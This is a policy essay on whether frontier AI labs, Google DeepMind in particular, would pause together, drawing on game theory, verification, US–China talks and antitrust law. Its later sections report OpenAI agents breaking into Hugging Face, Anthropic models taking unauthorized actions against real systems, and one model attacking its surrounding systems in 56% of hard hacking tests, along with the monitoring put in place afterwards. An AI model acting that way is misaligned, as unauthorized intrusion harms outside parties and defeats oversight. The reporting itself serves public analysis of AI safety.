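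Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left on the same day after 27 years. He is founding Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering, with three other prominent engineers who had worked at Google. Dean told the New York Times that a team outside a public company can make decisions that may not be in its purest financial interest. The same reasoning applies to decisions about slowing down. Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply the new company with computing power, so it is now also funding work outside its own lab on AI that improves AI.

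Kavukcuoglu has said that much of Gemini 4's improvement goes back to choices the lab made in about April or May, when Hassabis still ran it. The burst of releases that followed the change in leadership therefore stems partly from decisions made under Hassabis, who wanted a slower pace.

### Kavukcuoglu, Pichai and Brin on pace

Kavukcuoglu gave his fullest account of the lab's direction in an interview with the Financial Times. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) dates the interview to 29 November, and Mint dates it to 30 November. He called being at the frontier "priority zero", a term engineers use for a fault so urgent that everything else waits. His ranking implies that slowing down would wait too.

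Accounts of the interview differ on how much he credited recursive self-improvement for the better models and faster launches. The News International reports that he called it a major factor, while unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) reports that he attributed only part of the progress to it and did not say how much or fully describe the process. The only public figure dates from 2025, when, according to Xataka, Google said that AlphaEvolve, an agent built on Gemini, had made a key piece of Gemini's architecture run 23% faster. This saves computing power, but it is far less than a model designing its own replacement.

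Kavukcuoglu's promise never to give up human oversight entirely covers who supervises the work but not how fast it goes. It would also allow people to check a smaller and smaller share of the work, as long as that share never reached zero. A lab that wanted oversight to limit its speed could specify how much of each new model people must understand before work on the next one begins, but Kavukcuoglu did not.

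Pichai's remarks on pace have been about keeping up. On Alphabet's second-quarter earnings call, when 3.5 Pro was already late, he said he was excited by Google's progress at the frontier and confident that Gemini would keep its leading position, according to 凤凰网. In August he assured staff that Google had the talent, computing power and distribution to compete, Nolan reports. He was speaking to investors and worried employees, who did not want to hear about going slower.

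Sergey Brin, the Google co-founder who came back from retirement to work on Gemini, told Gemini staff in a February 2025 memo that the final race to AGI had begun. According to the New York Times, he wrote that Google could win if it greatly increased its efforts, and that working about 60 hours a week was most productive. The memo is nearly two years old, and no later statement by Brin on pace is known. But Xataka reports that he works with the researchers every day, and Kavukcuoglu said his involvement had given the work more focus, according to Mint. Brin was urging his staff to race through the same final steps to AGI that Hassabis wants the world's scientists to take together.

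### The bill for 2026

Alphabet expects to spend about $205 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure. In July it raised the figure from $190 billion, according to Business Standard. Investors are uneasy about the plan, and Xataka reports that Alphabet lost half a trillion dollars in market value over it on one day in the autumn.

The money pays for training bigger models, and also for the data centres Google needs to answer questions from hundreds of millions of Gemini users and serve its cloud customers. Spending this much makes a later pause more expensive, because a company that has paid for a data centre wants to use it. Google could bear that cost better than most companies, because if every lab stopped training, it could use its chips for its existing products. OpenAI and Anthropic have fewer other businesses to fall back on.

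Judging by the share price, Google's owners might resist a joint slowdown less strongly than a lone one. They sold in July when a flagship model was late, and again in the autumn when the cost of staying in the race rose. A slowdown that bound every lab would remove both worries, at least for a while.

### Two readings of the record

On one reading, Google does the opposite of what Hassabis recommends. He thinks AGI is two to three years away and wants the approach to it to take longer, yet the lab he founded is releasing models faster, using them to build the next ones and spending more than ever. Hassabis no longer controls Gemini, and the men who do talk about winning. His statements may even help the company by giving it a reputation for thoughtfulness without requiring it to change its schedule.

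On the other reading, anyone willing to stop only if the rest did would behave this way. A lab in that position has to keep up while it waits, partly because falling behind would leave it with little to bargain with. In August, when SemiAnalysis put Google eighth, a pause by Google would hardly have affected the frontier and would not have persuaded OpenAI or Anthropic to join. Kavukcuoglu's "priority zero" fits this reading too, since a pause that stopped every lab at once would leave Google near the front, where he wants it to be.

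The dates fit both readings, since each predicts that the lab will ship as fast as it can until the others agree to stop. The readings differ over steps that would lose Google little ground to its rivals. A company that was waiting for others would want them to know it, so it would say publicly what they had to do and how it would respond. Hassabis has done some of this in his own name, most recently by welcoming Amodei's call in September. Neither Pichai nor Kavukcuoglu is known to have said that Google would slow down if its rivals did. The second reading is consistent with Google's releases, but it is hard to reconcile with Pichai's and Kavukcuoglu's silence.

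## What it would take for the others to slow down

Hassabis told Chang he would back a pause if everyone else joined. Whether that could happen depends on who counts as everyone, who checks that they have stopped, and what triggers the pause. The answers have varied by speaker and occasion.

| Version | Who must join | Who checks | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger strikers' letter, September 2025 | Google DeepMind's main rivals, Western and Chinese | Nobody named | The rivals' agreement |
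| Chang's question, January 2026 | Every big AI company in the world | Nobody named | Regulation and society falling behind, so now |
| Hassabis's answer to her | The whole world, at least on minimum standards | Nobody named | AGI coming close |
| Hassabis's essay, July 2026 | The frontier labs | A US-led standards body under federal oversight | A serious enough situation, "if deemed necessary" |
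| Amodei's plan, September 2026 | Labs in democracies, then authoritarian states as far as possible | Evaluators inside each lab | Self-improving AI and the Hugging Face break-in, so now |

The condition Hassabis gave at Davos is the hardest to meet, because any government could block it. The versions that specify who would check compliance start with labs that Washington or its allies can influence and leave China for later.

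### A worked example

A simple model shows how much depends on the odds that a rival will also slow down. Two labs each choose whether to slow down or race. Each outcome has an illustrative score for how good it is for the lab making the choice, counting both safety and business.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab slows** | 4 | 0 |
| **Lab races** | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the lab thinks its rival will slow with probability p. Slowing is then worth 4p on average, since it is worth 4 if the rival also slows and nothing if it doesn't. Racing is worth 3 if the rival slows and 2 if the rival races, which averages 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Slowing is better when 4p > p + 2, so p must be above 2/3. A lab that put the probability at 60% would race, although it would prefer that both slowed, and its rival might be racing for the same reason.

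If the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the winner would take the whole market, racing is worth 3p + 2, which is more than 4p for any probability p. The lab would race even if it were certain that its rival would slow. This is the prisoners' dilemma, the term Hassabis uses for the AI race.

His answer to Chang implies the lower figure. She asked him to assume that everyone else was willing, which sets p at 1, and a lab that valued racing alone at 5 would have had to say no. But he was giving his own view, and nobody at Alphabet has said how much the company would value being the only lab still racing. His answer also gives no estimate of p, which a lab would need in practice.

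More rivals make the condition much harder to meet. Suppose the slowdown works only if five rivals join, for instance OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and one Chinese lab, and each is 90% likely to do so. If they decide independently, the chance that all five join is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 0.59. That is below the required 2/3, so the lab should race. With three rivals the chance would be about 0.73, and the lab should slow down.

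The labs would not really decide independently. Altman matched Amodei's promise on evaluators within hours, and if one lab's decision makes the next one's more likely, the true probability is higher than 0.59. The chance is still poor if "others" means every country.

The model also assumes that a lab cannot change its mind. A promise to slow "if others would" allows the lab to start racing again once it sees that they have not. Suppose it could tell a quarter of the way through. It would spend that quarter at 0 and the rest at 2, for an average of 1.5, and slowing would then pay whenever p was above 1/3. Quick detection halves the trust that the lab needs. (This holds only if the lab can recover the ground it lost, which people who think that a lead in AI keeps growing would doubt.)

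### Checking that a rival has slowed

An agreement could limit several things, some much easier to check than others. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, lists three that Amodei suggested: the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI.

Computing power is the easiest to check, because the biggest training runs need thousands of specialised chips and enormous amounts of electricity. Inspectors could count the chips and meter the power. But labs can also use these chips to answer customers' questions, so a busy data centre does not prove that a lab is training a new model. Inspectors would need records of what the chips were doing, which labs are reluctant to show anyone.

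OpenAI's partial pause in August illustrates the problem. The company stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on its newest models. It continued smaller training runs and tests, and reviewed its research workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. Someone monitoring its electricity use would probably have noticed little change, but someone with an employee's access could have seen which runs had stopped.

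Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. For now they can check only safety practices, because no lab has announced a limit on its training. They would also build more trust if every frontier lab had them. METR's staff at Anthropic can reassure Google about Anthropic, but Anthropic has no comparable view of Google.

Limits on self-improvement would be the hardest to check, because someone would have to measure how much of a lab's progress came from its own models. Kavukcuoglu has not given that figure even for Gemini.

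Verification across borders is even further off. Anthropic wrote in an account of its own security incidents that it supports "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development", but no two governments have yet agreed on how to monitor each other's training runs.

### China

In late September, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. They could not agree on a name for the dialogue. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese government calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on the site ChinaTechNews.com. The next exchange was due by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

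Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third summit of the year. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported an agreement that sounds close to the minimum standards Hassabis has asked for, and said the two men discussed superintelligence without defining it. The Reuters account in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, describes a narrower and more specific understanding that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. Treasury Secretary Bessent said this would not affect the two countries' competition for AI supremacy.

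That same day Trump spoke against global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's remarks don't show that China would slow down, but on this occasion it was Trump who resisted shared rules.

Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes how Amodei ranks the agreements that rival powers might reach by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Testing models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder, and a "speed limit" on self-improving AI would be harder still. The Shenzhen understanding belongs with the bans on particular uses, and Hassabis's minimum standards belong with the testing. The pause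 Hassabis told Chang he would support is more demanding than anything on Amodei's list.

Amodei thinks the speed limit is worth trying because a country that went from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would lose little of its strategic advantage. In the model, a mild slowdown reduces both what a side loses by slowing alone and what it gains by racing alone, so each side could accept a lower chance that the other would comply. That is a good reason to ask China for a slower pace before asking it for a halt.

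Chip controls, which Amodei urged at Davos, instead reduce the number of parties who have to agree. The Commerce Department tightened the controls on 16 November, three days before the summit, and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said China was probably "many years behind" in making its own chips. In January, Hassabis estimated that Chinese models were only about six months behind, so a lead in chips has not so far produced an equally long lead in AI.

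The controls also make the other route harder. China Daily, a state newspaper, called the pacing proposal a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The newspaper had noticed that Amodei wanted to slow his own side partly by keeping China behind. A government in China's position has little reason to accept inspectors in return.

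### Whether rivals may lawfully agree

Antitrust law may prevent American labs from making a deal even among themselves. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, including those that simply restrict output, without considering their benefits. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

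Holland & Knight thinks a court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction on output. If the court decided that restricting output was the agreement's sole purpose, a safety justification would be unlikely to save it. A promise to slow down collectively looks much riskier legally than a promise to fund safety research together while each lab sets its own timetable. The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’* compares the labs to carmakers. Four carmakers can legally each decide to add a safety feature before launching their next model, but they can't legally agree that none of them will build a faster car for several years.

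On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). According to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs say the companies agreed to slow down, largely through their leaders' public statements on 12 September, and that subscribers will get less for their money. The plaintiffs do not object to any company slowing down on its own.

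The evidence against Google looks thin. Hassabis wrote that the direction of an essay was correct, which is far from agreeing on a schedule, and Google kept releasing models. But the case shows that even vague approval can lead to a lawsuit. The plaintiffs also accept the one kind of slowdown that Hassabis considers useless and object to the kind he thinks would work.

Officials have offered little help. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning the big labs would be protecting themselves from competitors. The French company Mistral has made the same charge. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He said any frontier lab with a concrete concern would get a meeting, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. His department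 is reportedly considering new guidance.

He pointed to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing information on cyberattacks. It would be a good model for labs that want to warn one another about a dangerous flaw, but a poor one for a slowdown, because it covers technical threats and leaves out matters such as output and strategic plans.

Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work on safety. But Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by early October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a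 long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards and calling them safety measures. Another doubted that officials should trade off competition against safety at all, and thought a 1978 Supreme Court decision might forbid it.

A lab could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department would challenge a particular plan. That would lower the legal risk, but private plaintiffs and state governments could still sue. A government rule would be safer, because labs that obey the same law have not made a deal with one another. Each lab could also publish a limit based on its own models, such as stopping when it can no longer follow a model's reasoning. This should be legally safer than promising to stop when a rival does, which is the kind of condition Hassabis set, because no lab's decision would depend on another's.

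### What pausing alone achieved

Six months after Hassabis called a pause by one company useless, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their work without waiting for anyone.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI halted work in its research clusters where its best models could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company admitted to "great cost and delays to frontier research". It restarted the large run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments a few days later, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

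On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. It stopped external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. Most of the training had resumed by the start of September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

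Both companies were dealing with their own security failures, so neither seems to have stopped because the other did. Google is not known to have paused anything. The summer's events support Hassabis on the narrow question of whether one lab's pause makes others pause.

But the pauses were still useful. OpenAI used its pause to isolate its training systems from the internet and to monitor many more of its runs, which reduced the danger from its own models whatever its competitors were doing. It later gave its models impossible or very hard hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and it credits Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, so the pause explains at most part of the improvement.

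The safeguards seem to have spread further than the pauses. OpenAI now expects its staff to stop any activity that sets off its most serious alarm unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Anthropic has built a similar tool, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, so the company is accepting a small, permanent loss of speed.

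In the model, a lab with a score of 0 would not slow down alone. At 1, it would need only even odds that its rival would join. Above 2, it would slow down whatever the rival did. Both companies seem to have been in that position just after a break-in, when carrying on was dangerous and a few weeks' delay would do them little harm. A year's pause would hurt them far more. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed OpenAI's decision and argued that pacing means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes her but warns that market pressure will help decide how long such efforts last.

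### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic had once made a much stronger promise, to pause training powerful models on its own if their abilities outran its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026, when it updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on, the world could end up less safe, because the less careful developers would set the pace.

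This is very close to what Hassabis said at Davos a month earlier. It is a reasonable worry about a long pause by a leading lab, but a weaker reason for dropping a written promise, because the promise was useful to the other labs even if Anthropic never had to keep it. A lab that believed the promise could count on one rival to stop in an emergency, which raises p in the model. Once Anthropic made its restraint depend on others, each of them had one more reason to do the same.

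Anthropic paused some of its training that summer anyway, and in September it accepted embedded evaluators without conditions. So the withdrawal was a poor guide to what the company would do for a few weeks after an accident. How it would behave if stopping meant falling behind its competitors is still unknown.

### Cheap talk or a signal

Wright's objection, that Hassabis's offer was easy to make because nobody expected the others to agree, resembles the game theory idea of "cheap talk". A message is cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it. Cheap talk can still be useful when both sides gain from the truth. For example, two people who want to meet for lunch have no reason to lie about where they are going.

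The labs are in a worse position. In the model, a lab that means to race gets 3 if its rival slows down and 2 if its rival races, so it wants its rival to slow down and has a reason to sound willing to do the same. A sincere lab and an insincere one would both say "we would stop if you did", so a rival learns little from hearing it.

If two labs each wait for the other to slow down, both will keep racing, even if both are sincere. Somebody has to propose a date for all the labs to start slowing down. A government could do that, or a standards body could if the antitrust problem were solved. Hassabis's July essay leaves room for a body that would bring the labs together, so it is more useful than his answer to Chang, though less well known.

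Because of the lawsuit, a lab leader who publicly agrees to slow down together with competitors may now be giving evidence to the plaintiffs. Statements made despite that risk should be more believable, but there will probably be fewer of them.

Wright was mostly right about the Davos answer. Rivals could learn something from it about Hassabis's preferences, but almost nothing about Google's. The case for conditional statements is stronger when a company makes them and gives others a way to check them. Google could invite embedded evaluators without asking a competitor or breaking antitrust law, and it would lose little ground. Its rivals could then find out whether Gemini's training had slowed, which they would need to know before risking a slowdown themselves.
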